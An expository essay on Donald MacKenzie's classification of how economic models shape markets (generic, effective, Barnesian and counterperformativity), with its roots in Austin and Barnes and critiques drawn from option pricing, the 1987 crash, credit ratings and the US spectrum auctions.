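# MacKenzie's typology of performativity (generic, effective, Barnesian and counterperformativity) and its critics

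## The four categories and Barnes's self-referring knowledge

The performativity of economics is the claim that economics is sometimes part of the economic processes it describes. The idea has had a following in the sociology of science and of finance since the late 1990s. Its best-known classification comes from Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) distinguished generic, effective and Barnesian performativity, and added counterperformativity for cases where using a model makes it less accurate. The title adapts the economist Milton Friedman's remark that a theory is an engine for analysing the world, not a photograph of it. MacKenzie argued that financial economics had been an engine in a further sense, because it altered the markets it analysed.

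The classification covers what can happen when people start to use a model of their own market. Using it may change nothing, because they would have struck the same deals anyway. It may speed up trading or change the market in some other way that doesn't affect the model's accuracy. Or it may move prices closer to the model's predictions or further from them. This problem doesn't arise in most sciences. Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, observes that astronomy has never produced a planet by spreading a theory about one.

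The historians of economics Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah deny that calling a model performative explains anything. Some philosophers accept that theories can change markets but still dislike the word "performative".

### Austin and Callon

The word comes from J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who explained it to BBC radio listeners in 1956. Austin challenged the assumption that the only interesting thing about an utterance is whether it is true. Someone who says "I do" at the right moment in a wedding is, as Austin put it, "indulging in" a marriage rather than reporting on it. For the words to work, both partners must be legally free to marry, as MacKenzie and Bamford recall in *Counterperformativity*, and an authorised person must conduct the ceremony. If such conditions are not met, the utterance misfires.

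In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon applied the term to economics, which in his account "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". He used "economics" very broadly, to mean any activity, academic or not, that aims to understand, analyse or equip markets. He later wrote that a discourse is performative if it helps to construct the reality it describes, and then, a couple of pages on, that all science is performative. Ortmann points out that these claims cannot both be right, and credits MacKenzie with resolving the conflict by making the strong sense of performativity a subset of the weak one.

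### The definitions and how they nest

MacKenzie's definitions cover any "aspect" of economics, which may be a theory, a model, a concept, a procedure or a data set.

- **Generic performativity**: market participants, regulators or others in the economy use an aspect of economics.
- **Effective performativity**: that use makes a difference to economic processes, compared with what would have happened without it.
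- **Barnesian performativity**: the use makes economic processes more like their depiction by the model.
- **Counterperformativity**: the use makes economic processes less like their depiction by the model.

Effective performativity is a subset of generic performativity, because a model must be used for its use to have effects. Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity are separate subsets of effective performativity. A model might also have an effect that belongs to neither, such as helping traders agree on deals faster while leaving prices as far from its predictions as before. MacKenzie drew the four categories as nested sets and warned that their sizes in the drawing are arbitrary, because he had not tried to estimate how common each kind is.

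Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity stay separate only when each label describes a stated feature of a market over a stated period. The same model could pull one group of prices towards its predictions and push another group away, or do the first in one decade and the second in the next, so neither label applies to a model permanently. MacKenzie's own usage allows for this, since he speaks of a phase of Barnesian performativity that can pass.

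Index funds illustrate the scheme. The Capital Asset Pricing Model, finance theory's standard account of the trade-off between risk and expected return, implied that all investors hold the same mix of risky assets, namely the market itself. This was plainly false, which troubled William Sharpe, who developed the model. In the early 1970s firms began to offer funds that simply hold the shares in a broad index, an idea with roots in financial economics. As these funds grew popular, more investors came to hold much the same portfolio, and the prediction became, in MacKenzie's phrase, "less untrue". The theory was used, its use had an effect, and that effect brought investors' behaviour closer to the model. It is still open to doubt that the theory's use had an effect, because index funds charge low fees and might have attracted savers even if nobody had written down the theory.

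Counterperformativity occurs when the use of a model itself makes a market depart from the model. Many finance models, for example, assume that anyone can buy or sell at the current price without moving it. If a great many traders follow the same model and it leads them all to sell on the same afternoon, their selling moves the price, and the assumption fails because people relied on it. MacKenzie and Bamford insist that this is narrower than ordinary failure, which is normal because markets seldom if ever match a model exactly.

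### What one would have to show

Researchers can in principle identify generic performativity by observation. They need to find out whether people in the market use economics, which means checking procedures and equipment as well as what people say and write, because a routine can include a formula that nobody discusses. Records may be too thin to settle the question, but it is clear what evidence would settle it.

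Observation alone will rarely establish that economics has had an effect, because people may use it as a gloss on something they would have done anyway. Mirowski and Nik-Khah suspect roughly this of the game theory in the American spectrum auctions. Ideally, one would compare the same process with and without the economics. Real situations differ in other ways too, so MacKenzie concedes that attributing a difference to the economics will often involve some conjecture.

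Ortmann thinks the line between generic and effective performativity is unsound for a deeper reason. Participants are part of the process, so they cannot switch to a different model without changing the process to some extent. MacKenzie has a partial answer, since the definition in the book's text requires a *significant* difference in features or outcomes. A trader who adopts a new formula but keeps quoting the same prices has changed a habit, but nothing that matters to anyone else. However, MacKenzie does not say how large a difference must be to count as significant, and two careful researchers could easily classify the same case differently.

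To identify Barnesian performativity or counterperformativity, researchers need evidence that a model is used and has an effect, and they must also judge whether its use made the market more or less like the model. The natural method is to compare prices, and conditions such as the cost of trading, before and after the model's adoption. Movement towards the model is consistent with Barnesian performativity but does not prove it, because something else may have caused the change.

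Fit is hard to measure. Economists testing whether markets are efficient asked whether any strategy earned excess returns, and in the early years they usually relied on the Capital Asset Pricing Model to define "excess". An anomaly could therefore mean that the market was inefficient or that the model was wrong. An assumption about how prices move also shaped the data, through a sensible check for typing errors. The Center for Research in Security Prices in Chicago produced the tapes of monthly stock returns that were the main source for such tests. Its computers picked out any price that jumped by more than about ten per cent plus a dollar and then jumped back by a similar amount. The Center reasoned that one month's price change is nearly independent of the next, so a neat reversal was probably a mistake.

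None of this led MacKenzie to give up the inner categories. Dropping them would mean dropping the question of whether finance theory helped to create the world it described. He treats that as a question of historical causation, which evidence can inform but never quite settle. That seems right, though it means the most interesting labels in the scheme will also be the least certain.

### Barnes on coins, leaders and outlaws

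"Barnesian" refers to Barry Barnes, a founding member of the Science Studies Unit at Edinburgh. Barnes's 1983 paper "Social Life as Bootstrapped Induction" gave a general account of social life that started from the collective, the idea that people are never truly independent of one another. Haddow and Barnes (2018), in *STS and the Importance of Being a Collective*, present this as the most basic and lasting idea in Barnes's work. David Bloor, Barnes's Edinburgh colleague, explains the 1983 paper's argument most clearly.

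Bloor (2016), in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*, argues that a metal disc is a coin because people regard it, treat it and refer to it as one, not because of anything in the metal. He uses "call" as shorthand for all of these. A person who calls the disc a coin is referring to its status rather than to the metal, and that status consists in other people calling it a coin. Each person therefore refers to something independent of themselves, the references that everyone else makes, while the system as a whole refers to nothing outside itself. Bloor accepts that this is circular but denies that the circularity is a defect. He adds that it is not only talk, since a person who has nothing that people will call money is limited in what they can eat.

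A shopper sees that traders take these discs, infers that the next trader will take them too, and so accepts some as change. This gives anyone watching further evidence that people take the discs. Induction normally runs from observed cases to a fact that would hold whatever anyone inferred, but the fact that people take the discs consists of what they do because of this same inference. Barnes uses the term "bootstrapped induction" for inference that helps to make itself true because people are partly inferring something about their own shared belief.

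By contrast, people apply some words by inspecting a thing. Bloor's example is "pendulum". A teacher points to a few swinging weights, and the pupil learns to pick out others. Barnes, in *Concept Application as Social Activity*, shows that even this has a collective side. No two instances are identical and there is no scale for measuring resemblance, so past examples never determine the next use, and a community has to settle what counts as similar enough. But calling something a pendulum doesn't change how it swings. Barnes also notes that a community can agree in its routine use of such a word and later decide that it was wrong all along. Doctors tell the living from the dead every day without hesitation, yet they might one day decide that they had been doing it wrongly. It is harder to imagine a country discovering that its money had never been money. A single coin can be a forgery, but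 only if people accept other coins as genuine.

MacKenzie takes three illustrations from Barnes, which differ in whose beliefs they depend on. Money depends on nearly everyone treating it as money, while a leader needs only followers who regard him or her as the leader. An absolute monarch can make Robin Hood an outlaw by designating him one, but only while subjects and sheriffs treat the monarch's word as binding, so this case also depends, indirectly, on a circle of mutual reference. It is also the closest of the three to Austin's wedding, where the words work because of arrangements already in place.

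A pricing model differs from all of these cases because declaring that a price conforms to the model does not make it conform. People have to trade on the model and others have to respond. The result is a matter of degree, since Barnesian performativity requires only that the market become *more* like the model. MacKenzie takes from Barnes the idea of a loop, in which knowledge guides a practice and the practice then confirms the knowledge. In a 1988 book Barnes described society as "a distribution of self-referring knowledge substantially confirmed by the practice it sustains", and MacKenzie applies that description to the traders who used the Black–Scholes model of option prices.

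### From "Austinian" to "Barnesian", and a later scheme

MacKenzie originally used the name "Austinian" rather than "Barnesian." *The Big Bad Wolf and the Rational Market* (MacKenzie 2004) distinguished two kinds of performativity: "generic," in which economic practices perform markets and other economic relations, and "Austinian," in which economics brings into being the relationships it describes. By 2006, MacKenzie had narrowed "generic" from a thesis about how markets come to exist to the claim only that somebody uses some economics. The new category of effective performativity covered the claim that this use matters.

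"Austinian" became "Barnesian" with its definition unchanged, as Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, points out. MacKenzie's explanation in the book is that readers took the old label as a reference to linguistic philosophy, when he had wanted to invoke sociology. MacKenzie (2006), in *Is Economics Performative?*, went further, in a passage that Mäki quotes: to analyse performative utterances with linguistic philosophy alone is to treat them as "magic". Mäki finds this a poor reason, because Austin's own conditions for a successful utterance already included social conventions and people of the right standing. He is correct about Austin. But there is a better reason for the change than the one MacKenzie gave. "I apologise" is complete once the speaker has said it, whereas a model that gains accuracy through use does so over months or years, by feedback, and feedback is Barnes's subject. (Mäki's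 larger complaint, that causal effects of this sort should not go under the name of performativity at all, applies equally to both labels.)

MacKenzie has since co-written a different typology, *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 3,532 publications with "performativity" in the title, from gender studies to geography. It defines performativity as a representational intervention, meaning a material act of describing something that affects one or more parts of a social and technical arrangement. It sorts cases by what the description changes. This may be a device, such as a price or a ranking; an actor, as when repeated norms form a person's gender; another representation, as when national statistics gave rise to "the economy" as an object; or a network of relations, where the review places the Chicago options exchange. *How Performativity Works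 Across Disciplines*, a plain-language summary by Caliskan, one of the four co-authors, presents the scheme as a guard against the slogan that everything is performative.

The four modes overlap by design, and the same police force can count as an actor, a device or a representation, depending on the inquiry. They do not replace the 2006 categories, because showing that a model reorganised a network does not show whether the network came to resemble the model. The new definition also excludes mere use, since it requires an effect. Counterperformativity changes meaning too. Unal and colleagues, who leave it for future work, describe it as effects that undermine or diverge from an intervention's intended *goals*, whereas the 2006 test was the model's *accuracy*. A trader who uses a model purely to make money may succeed and still leave the market less like the model than before, which is counterperformativity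 only in the 2006 sense. The older definition is more useful for questions about whether a model fits its market.

### Why not just "self-fulfilling prophecy"?

In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton (the father of Robert C. Merton, who helped to create option theory) introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that becomes true because people act on it. His best-known example is a bank that fails because depositors believe it is unsound and withdraw their money. MacKenzie gives three reasons for not treating Barnesian performativity as a new label for the self-fulfilling prophecy, or counterperformativity as one for the self-negating prophecy.

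One reason for the new terms is that they present the strong cases as subsets of something more general, the building of economics into the infrastructure of markets. That is a fair reason to want several related terms, but it doesn't show that the narrowest of them, Barnesian performativity, differs from Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy.

A more substantial reason is that "prophecy" suggests a belief in somebody's head, while a model can be built into algorithms, procedures and equipment, and so affect a market even if the people using it doubt it or have never heard of it. Evidence from outside finance also suggests that belief is unnecessary. Unal and colleagues cite research by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools, which changed their behaviour in response to rankings though nobody involved really believed that the numbers captured differences in quality. But this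 reason also moves MacKenzie some way from Barnes. Bloor's wide sense of "calling" can include a sceptic who goes along with a ranking, because going along with it is a way of treating it as valid. It is much less clear that it can include a clerk who presses a button without knowing that there is a model behind it, since the clerk makes no reference to anyone else's references. The category named after Barnes therefore includes cases that his mechanism, at least as Bloor presents it, does not obviously explain.

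MacKenzie's remaining reason is that Merton's phrase suggests pathology, a false or arbitrary belief that comes true only because it spread. This is accurate about Merton, but Bloor treats it as Merton's mistake, not a feature of the idea. Merton disapproved of bank runs and racial prejudice, so he used the mechanism only to explain things that go wrong, even though a sound bank also depends on depositors who believe it is sound and leave their money there. Bloor then uses this broader version of the self-fulfilling prophecy to explain how Barnes's self-reference works over time. If that is legitimate, MacKenzie is objecting only to a connotation, which a writer could address in a sentence without coining a term.

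A claim about finance that MacKenzie ties to the same reason does survive. He argues that traders' use of an arbitrary formula for option prices could not have made it true for long, however eminent its backers, because the people who used it would have lost money. No choice of terminology can establish this, so support for it has to be sought in records of what traders did and what options cost.

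## Market histories and price records: options, the 1987 crash and credit ratings

MacKenzie's main case is the trade in share options in Chicago between 1973 and 1987. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed "strike" price on or up to a given date. If the strike price is $100 and the share trades at $120 on that date, the option is worth $20, but if the share trades below $100, the option is worthless. People had traded options for centuries without an agreed way to calculate what an option should cost before it expired.

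### Pricing an option by copying it

Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published their option-pricing model in 1973, and Robert C. Merton gave the derivation more or less its present form. The central idea is the replicating portfolio, a holding of shares and borrowed cash that pays exactly what the option pays. Suppose a share costs $100 today, will be worth either $120 or $80 when the option expires, and traders can borrow without interest. Someone who borrows $40 and buys half a share will end up with $20 if the price rises ($60 less the loan) and nothing if it falls ($40 less the loan). A call option with a strike price of $100 pays the same amounts. The portfolio costs $10 of the trader's own money, so the option should cost $10 too, whether or not people expect the share to rise. If the prices differed, anyone could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and keep the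 difference without risk.

Real share prices move in many small steps, so the trader has to keep adjusting the number of shares. Black, Scholes and Merton assumed that these adjustments cost nothing, and that prices follow a random walk in which very large moves hardly ever happen. Their formula uses the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, meaning how widely its price fluctuates. Traders can look up the first four, but the formula needs future volatility, which nobody can observe. They can instead put in the option's market price and solve for the volatility that would produce it, which is called the implied volatility. In the model, volatility is a property of the share, so all options on one share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices.

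### Price sheets and "buying volatility"

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973, and a few traders were ready to use the Black-Scholes model almost at once. Traders could not take computers onto the trading floor, and most found programmable calculators too slow. Fischer Black therefore sold printed sheets of theoretical prices, which traders rolled into tight cylinders so that only the rows they needed showed. In 1975 the sheets for 100 shares cost $300 a month. They also gave each option's "delta", the number of shares needed to hedge an option on a block of 100.

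Not everyone relied on the model. A 1979 manual listed nine services that offered option values, and four of them derived the values from statistical studies of past prices instead. One trader remembered a colleague asking "What's this Black-Scholes?" in the early 1980s. But generic performativity requires only that some people in the market use the model, and the sheets show that some did.

Option-pricing models had their clearest effect on how firms organised their trading. At O'Connor and Associates, a Chicago firm founded in 1977, a manager would tell the morning meeting that the firm wanted to buy volatility, or had bought too much of it the day before. Traders on different exchanges signalled the implied volatilities at which they could buy, and headquarters compared dozens of different contracts on a single scale. Calculating an implied volatility requires an option-pricing model,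 so the firm could not have coordinated its traders this way without one. This is good evidence of effective performativity, whether or not the model also changed prices.

The model also affected the rules of trading. Black and Scholes had assumed that investors could borrow the whole price of a share, which was plainly false in 1973 because the Federal Reserve's Regulation T stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes how the model then became the basis of an exemption that let professional market makers borrow the full cost of a hedge if their shareholdings stayed close to the ratio the model gave. The use of the model had made one of its assumptions true, at least for these traders. This is a small case of Barnesian performativity, but it is unusually easy to trace because the model had its effect through a rule and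 not through thousands of separate trades.

Other assumptions also became more realistic as commissions fell and short selling (selling borrowed shares) became easier. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, attribute the theory's empirical success to such changes and to its use in arbitrage, not simply to the discovery of existing price patterns. But better technology and free-market campaigners also helped lower costs. Healy (2006), in *mackenzies engine*, objects that much of this history is ordinary institution-building and political lobbying, which sociologists already knew how to explain. That objection has force against the broad story of the market's growth, but less against the Regulation T exemption, which depended on the model's own hedging ratio.

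### Spreading and Rubinstein's test

The model fitted badly at first. Mathew Gladstein, a trader at the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the exchange's opening day. Actual prices were 30 to 40 per cent higher. Gladstein rang Scholes to complain that the model was "a joke". After Scholes had checked the figures, Gladstein asked his firm for more money so that he could sell the overpriced options. Black and Scholes had earlier tested the model on a New York broker's records and found only an approximate fit. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that early Chicago prices were further from the model than the New York prices were. By the second half of the 1970s, according to MacKenzie, the discrepancies in Chicago had become too small to matter economically.

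One practice that could have narrowed them is "spreading", which Black explained to subscribers in the introduction to the sheets. Suppose a share trades at $100 and two call options on it expire in three months. The first, with a strike price of $100, sells for about $5, which implies a volatility of 25 per cent (ignoring interest). The second, with a strike price of $110, sells for about $3.40, which implies 35 per cent. In the model, both figures are the volatility of the same share over the same three months, so they cannot both be right. At 25 per cent, the second option would be worth only about $1.70.

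A spreader buys the first option and sells the second, using the two deltas to set quantities that guard against small moves in the share price. In this case, the spreader sells about nine of the second option for every five of the first. The buying pushes the first option's price up, and the selling pushes the second's down. If enough traders do this, the implied volatilities might move to 28 and 32 per cent, and then closer still. The traders don't need to know the share's true volatility, because they rely only on the model's assumption that it has a single value.

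Mark Rubinstein, a financial economist who had also traded options, used the same comparison to test the model. He took Chicago records from August 1976 to August 1978 and checked whether implied volatility was the same across strike prices. For options on the same share with the same expiry, prices typically differed from the model's by around 2 per cent. For the share-index options introduced in the 1980s, the typical gap was nearer 1 per cent. These are very good results by the standards of social science. But the test measured the same discrepancies that spreaders made money by removing, so the model may have passed partly because traders were using it. The evidence for this is circumstantial, as MacKenzie acknowledges.

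### Why a wrong formula would not have done as well

To support the claim that an arbitrary formula could not have lasted, MacKenzie imagines that Black and Scholes made an algebra mistake that nobody noticed, and that traders adopted a formula giving half or double the correct value.

If the formula gave $5, half the correct value in the earlier example, a trader could buy the option at that price, borrow half a share, sell it for $50, lend out $40 and keep the remaining $5. At expiry, the repaid loan and the option would cover the cost of returning the half share, whether its price had risen or fallen. If the formula gave $20, the trader would sell the option, spend $10 on the replicating portfolio and keep the other $10. People who trusted the formula would be on the losing side of these deals and would eventually stop trusting it.

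This prevents large errors from lasting, but an error of a few per cent can survive if exploiting it costs more than it yields, and trading was expensive in 1973. A widely shared formula could therefore have some influence on where prices settled, but only within limits that the formula did not set.

Healy thinks that MacKenzie concedes this point early in the book and then makes too little of it. Traders using a wrong formula could have hunted for discrepancies in the same way, and they would have lost money. The spreading mechanism therefore cannot explain by itself why this formula lasted. Part of the explanation has to be that Black, Scholes and Merton discovered something about how options should be priced under the market's rules. Healy still sees a role for performativity, because the model's fit improved and later got worse, which would be odd if the model had simply been true all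 along. He compares the formula to a winning trick in a game, which works under the existing rules but changes the game once everybody knows it. This comparison treats discovery and performativity as compatible, which seems the right way to read the episode.

### What the price records can show

The fall in option prices after 1973 is weak evidence for the Black-Scholes model's influence, because the market changed at the same time. Until then brokers had sold options as one-off contracts, often to members of the public who could not easily compare prices. The new exchange offered standard contracts and let professionals compete to buy and sell them. This competition would probably have lowered prices even without the model.

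The agreement between implied volatilities is better evidence. Competition could explain cheaper options, but it does not obviously explain the pattern across strike prices that the model requires. That pattern also disappeared after the crash of October 1987, although professionals were still competing on organised exchanges, so competition alone does not seem to produce it.

Researchers most need a good picture of prices before the model existed. Studies by Moore and Juh and by Mixon found that older option prices already showed broad features of the model, and Moore and Juh credit earlier investors with an intuitive grasp of what determines an option's value. The mathematician Edward Thorp and the economist Sheen Kassouf were already hedging options with shares, using the same hedging ratio that Black and Scholes later derived, and Thorp had worked with a closely related equation. These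 findings narrow the Barnesian claim but do not refute it. If prices already roughly matched the model, its use can explain only the later improvement in fit, and some of the trading that produced that improvement might have happened without it.

The fit between the model and market prices is hard to measure. Nobody can observe future volatility, so the model gives no single correct price to compare with the market's. Rubinstein avoided this problem by comparing options with one another, which tests whether prices are consistent but not whether their overall level is right. The market price itself was also hard to determine. In one case that MacKenzie takes from Rubinstein's paper, shares in Polaroid stayed at $37.50 while the same option traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50. Rubinstein used weighted averages and left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day because he considered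 prices then artificial. He had sensible reasons, such as old orders carried over from the day before. But trading was often most frantic in those minutes, so the good fit he found applies to calmer periods.

Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, makes the more basic criticism that the model never became self-fulfilling. Brisset takes the 1987 crash as empirical proof that the financial world never fitted the economic theory behind the formula, including the random walk in share prices. If that theory had been correct, the fall in share-index futures on 19 October 1987 would have had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

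Brisset is right that the model as a whole did not come true. Traders can bring option prices into line with one another without making shares follow a random walk, and it is hard to see how spreading could have made them do so. But the Barnesian category requires only that some stated feature of the market move towards the model, and Rubinstein's results are about option prices. The crash is also imperfect evidence for the word "never". If trading based on the model helped to cause it, the crash may be better evidence about the market of 1987 than about the market of 1978. Brisset could find better support in the work of the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, who argued in the 1960s that extreme price changes are much more common than the standard random walk allows. The defensible claim is that the model's use probably helped to make option prices more consistent with it for about a decade,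 while one of its main assumptions about shares remained false.

### Portfolio insurance and the 1987 crash

MacKenzie and Bamford describe three ways using a model can make it less accurate, and they don't regard the list as complete. The first is hedging that moves the market. A put option, the right to sell at a fixed price, protects an investor against a fall but is expensive. In 1976 the financial economist Hayne Leland realised that investors could get similar protection by trading to imitate a put's replicating portfolio. The method became known as portfolio insurance, and large investors took it up during the 1980s as share prices boomed.

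To imitate a put, an investor has to sell more as the market falls. A fund that has sold the equivalent of 30 of every 100 shares might have to increase that to 60 after a sharp drop. One small fund can do this without noticeably moving the price, but if many large funds do it together, their sales push the price down further, which requires more sales. The model assumes that trading does not affect prices, and its users' own sales make that assumption false.

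On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6 per cent. The broader S&P 500 index fell by about 20 per cent, and S&P 500 futures, in which portfolio insurers did most of their selling, fell by 29 per cent. Leland's firm could not complete all the sales its method required, and its futures trader warned that trying to do so would send prices to zero.

Whether the 1987 crash was a case of counterperformativity depends on how much portfolio insurers contributed to it, and MacKenzie and Bamford accept that nobody can be sure of that, even in retrospect. Futures fell further than shares, which fits the view that the insurers' selling made the crash worse. But other frightened investors were selling too, and futures were a quick way for anyone to sell.

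A second causal claim concerns the crash's lasting effect on option prices. Before the crash, a graph of implied volatility against strike price was roughly flat, as the model requires. Afterwards it sloped or curved, and it had not flattened again three decades later. Index options that protect against a steep fall became relatively expensive. Traders might have started charging more for that protection after any crash, whatever its cause. If portfolio insurance played only a small part in the 1987 crash, the model failed because events exposed a bad assumption, rather than because its use changed the market. The change in option prices is well established, but it remains uncertain whether it was a case of counterperformativity.

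### Gaming the credit-rating models

In the second mechanism, people exploit a model without any feedback through hedging. Before the banking crisis of 2007–08, rating agencies used mathematical models to grade securities built from mortgages and other debts. The agencies published the details of the models and let the banks that built these securities download the software. A bank could then change the mix of debts and rerun the model until it found the highest-paying mix that still earned a top rating. Some firms automated the search, and two of MacKenzie's interviewees had helped write programs for it.

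Lenders charge riskier borrowers more, so choosing the highest-paying mix of debts roughly means choosing the riskiest one. More exactly, it means choosing debts whose risk the model understates, since the rating would otherwise have dropped. The ratings stayed much the same while the debts behind them got worse, and the demand for such debts encouraged careless lending. Securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, defaulted at around a hundred times the rates that the agency Standard & Poor's assumed in the model it used in 2006.

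That difference cannot all be attributed to gaming. House prices fell, and a model built on experience from better years could have gone badly wrong even if every bank had used it honestly. MacKenzie and Bamford reply that the model's assumptions were reasonable given that experience, and that the banks' use of the model then helped to make them unreasonable. The evidence for this mechanism is stronger than in the 1987 case because there is direct testimony that firms searched for weaknesses in the models. However, there is no estimate of how much lower defaults would have been if the agencies had kept their software to themselves.

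### A risk model chosen in the hope that it would be wrong

In the third mechanism, people want the model to become less accurate. The Options Clearing Corporation stands between the buyer and seller of every exchange-traded option in the United States, so its failure would halt that trade. It protects itself by requiring deposits, called margin, and raising them when its risk model shows that positions have become more dangerous. The crash of 1987 had shown how suddenly such demands can grow. At another clearinghouse, run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, losing traders normally owed about $120 million at the end of a day. On the evening of the crash, MacKenzie reports, they owed about twenty times as much.

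The Corporation's staff came to think that a model based on the normal distribution, or bell curve, could make a crisis worse. Extreme moves are so rare under that distribution that a single one greatly changes the estimate of risk. If a price moves by 1 per cent a day for 29 days and by 20 per cent on the thirtieth, the usual measure of its daily volatility almost quadruples. The margin requirement would then jump on the day of the large move, and traders who had to raise cash might sell and push prices further.

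The Corporation switched to a Lévy distribution, one of the "fat-tailed" distributions that Mandelbrot had championed. Under this distribution, extreme moves are infrequent but normal, so when one happens the estimates barely change and margin does not suddenly rise. The staff adopted a model that allowed for catastrophes because they hoped that using it would make them less likely.

An interviewee from the Corporation explained this reasoning, so there is good evidence of what its staff intended, but much less that the change worked. Even in a fat-tailed market most years pass without a crash, so a quiet period after the switch would be about what the new model predicts. To show counterperformativity, researchers would need to find a large price shock after which margin demands stayed moderate, and show credibly that the old model would have forced enough selling to deepen the fall.

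## A disputed case study: the US spectrum auctions

In the US spectrum auctions, economists helped to write the rules of a new market, so their influence ought to be easier to see than in options trading, which existed long before traders had a good model of it. In 1994 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, began to auction licences to use parts of the radio spectrum for mobile services. It had given licences away after slow hearings until 1982, and then by lotteries, which some people entered only to resell whatever they won. The auctions raised billions of dollars, and economists gave much of the credit to game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice.

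Michel Callon and the philosopher Francesco Guala treated the auctions as a prime example of economics making a market. But after working through the FCC's archives, Nik-Khah (2005) concluded in *Designs on the Mechanism* that the strategic aims of a few large telecommunications companies had displaced the economists' scientific aims.

### Selling licences that belong together

Spectrum licences are hard to auction because the value of one depends on who holds the others. Suppose a company would pay $100 million for two neighbouring licences but only $30 million for either alone. Two local companies want one licence each and would pay $40 million for it. The first company values the pair most, but if it can bid only on single licences, it has to offer more than $40 million for each. It could win one and then be outbid for the other, having paid over $40 million for a licence worth $30 million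 to it, so a cautious company might not bid at all.

A combinatorial auction removes this risk by accepting bids on packages. The first company could offer $81 million for the pair and would pay nothing if it lost. But package bids create a free-rider problem. If the first company valued the pair at only $70 million, the local companies ought to win, since the licences are worth $80 million to them. Each would prefer the other to raise its bid far enough to beat the package, and if both hold back, the first company wins despite valuing the licences less.

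The FCC chose a simultaneous multiple-round auction without package bids. All the licences are on sale at once, bidders see the current offers after each round, and they can switch to other licences as prices rise. A company that wants a group of licences can therefore adjust its plans, although it pays a penalty for withdrawing a bid. If a company holds back, an "activity rule" gradually reduces the number of licences it may bid for, so that bidders can't wait until the end to reveal their intentions.

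### Why it looked like a showcase

Guala (2007), in *How to Do Things with Experimental Economics*, distinguishes two ways of using experiments. In many laboratory games, people cooperate when standard theory predicts they will act selfishly. A "tester" concludes that the theory is false. A "builder" asks what conditions would make people behave as the theory predicts, or produce some other desired result, and then tries to create those conditions. Guala thinks the builders have been more successful because they treat performativity as a resource rather than a nuisance.

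The spectrum auctions were largely a work of practical engineering. Experimental economists tested the rules with volunteers, looked for loopholes and helped turn the design into software. Santos and Rodrigues (2009) report in *Economics as Social Engineering?* that bidding patterns and price movements in the laboratory resembled those in the real auctions. Guala (2001) had also pointed out that companies hired game theorists to advise them on bidding, which made the theory's assumptions about rational players more likely to hold. If that is right, it is a plausible route to Barnesian performativity, since the theorists' advice would have made companies more like the players in the theory.

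Callon accepted that the final design was a patchwork from competing groups of economists. He still held that the game theorists had won the battle over the design and that the new market would have been unimaginable without their economics. MacKenzie took a similar view in 2002, when he called game theory a "constitutive, performative part of the process".

### Who employed the theorists

The fullest published reply is "Markets Made Flesh", a chapter by Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah in *Do Economists Make Markets?*, edited by MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu (2007). It begins with the aims Congress set for the FCC. These were to bring new services to the public quickly, including in rural areas, to recover part of the spectrum's value for the public, to promote efficient use, and to spread licences widely, including among small firms, rural telephone companies and businesses owned by women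 and members of minority groups. The FCC reduced these aims to awarding each licence to whoever valued it most. Game theorists had tools for that aim, and not all economists would have chosen it.

The FCC's chairman, Reed Hundt, then had the idea to ask for game-theoretic advice in the notice inviting comments on the proposed rules. No FCC notice had done this before, and the request prompted telephone companies to hire their own game theorists, whose recommendations tended to suit their clients. TDS planned to buy small licences around large markets such as Chicago and wanted to know who would hold the city's licence before it bid on the surrounding areas, so its consultants recommended selling the licences one after another. Bell Atlantic's consultants proposed a mixture of sequential and simultaneous sales. MCI wanted a nationwide block and supported sealed bids for a nationwide package.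 Other large companies feared that such a block would put MCI far ahead of them, and game theorists working for several large companies argued against package bids.

Most auction theory dealt with the sale of a single item, and two of the theorists involved, Preston McAfee and John McMillan, wrote that no theorem specified the best design for the spectrum auction. Mirowski and Nik-Khah argue that better mathematics would not have settled the choice of design, because the economists also disagreed about what the auction was for. Package bids, for example, help companies that want several licences, which some economists considered efficient and others considered biased.

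According to Mirowski and Nik-Khah, most of the economists had opposed the simultaneous design, but the FCC announced a consensus in favour of it. The FCC also decided to run the auction by computer and, when attempts to produce a prototype failed, turned to experimental economists who had earlier demonstrated auction software at the California Institute of Technology. The experimenters had to settle questions that the game theorists regarded as mere programming, such as what happens when a bidder withdraws a winning bid at the very end. People usually credit the activity rule to the game theorists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, but Mirowski and Nik-Khah trace its final form to the experimenters' worry that prices might not settle.

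The results fell well short of what Congress had asked for. In a 2008 article that Santos and Rodrigues quote at length, Nik-Khah reports that many buyers defaulted on their down payments, which delayed the use of the licences. Large companies financed most of the "small" businesses that won. Winners neglected rural areas in favour of big cities, and mergers and bankruptcies left few companies holding the licences. Nik-Khah concedes that the auctions earned the government more than hearings or lotteries would have. The economist Peter Cramton judged them a success for both government and bidders, but admitted that any auction would compare well with the FCC's earlier methods and that nobody could say exactly how efficient the spectrum auctions had been.

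### Guala's reply

Nik-Khah (2006), in *What the FCC auctions can tell us about the performativity thesis*, concluded that game theory had not dictated the auctions' format, so the auctions had not made the theory "true" by construction. Guala (2006), in *Getting the FCC auctions straight*, replied that theory and experiment had helped to show that the simultaneous design was better than the combinatorial one. He thought Nik-Khah's account did not undermine the performativity approach, though he also called their two accounts largely complementary.

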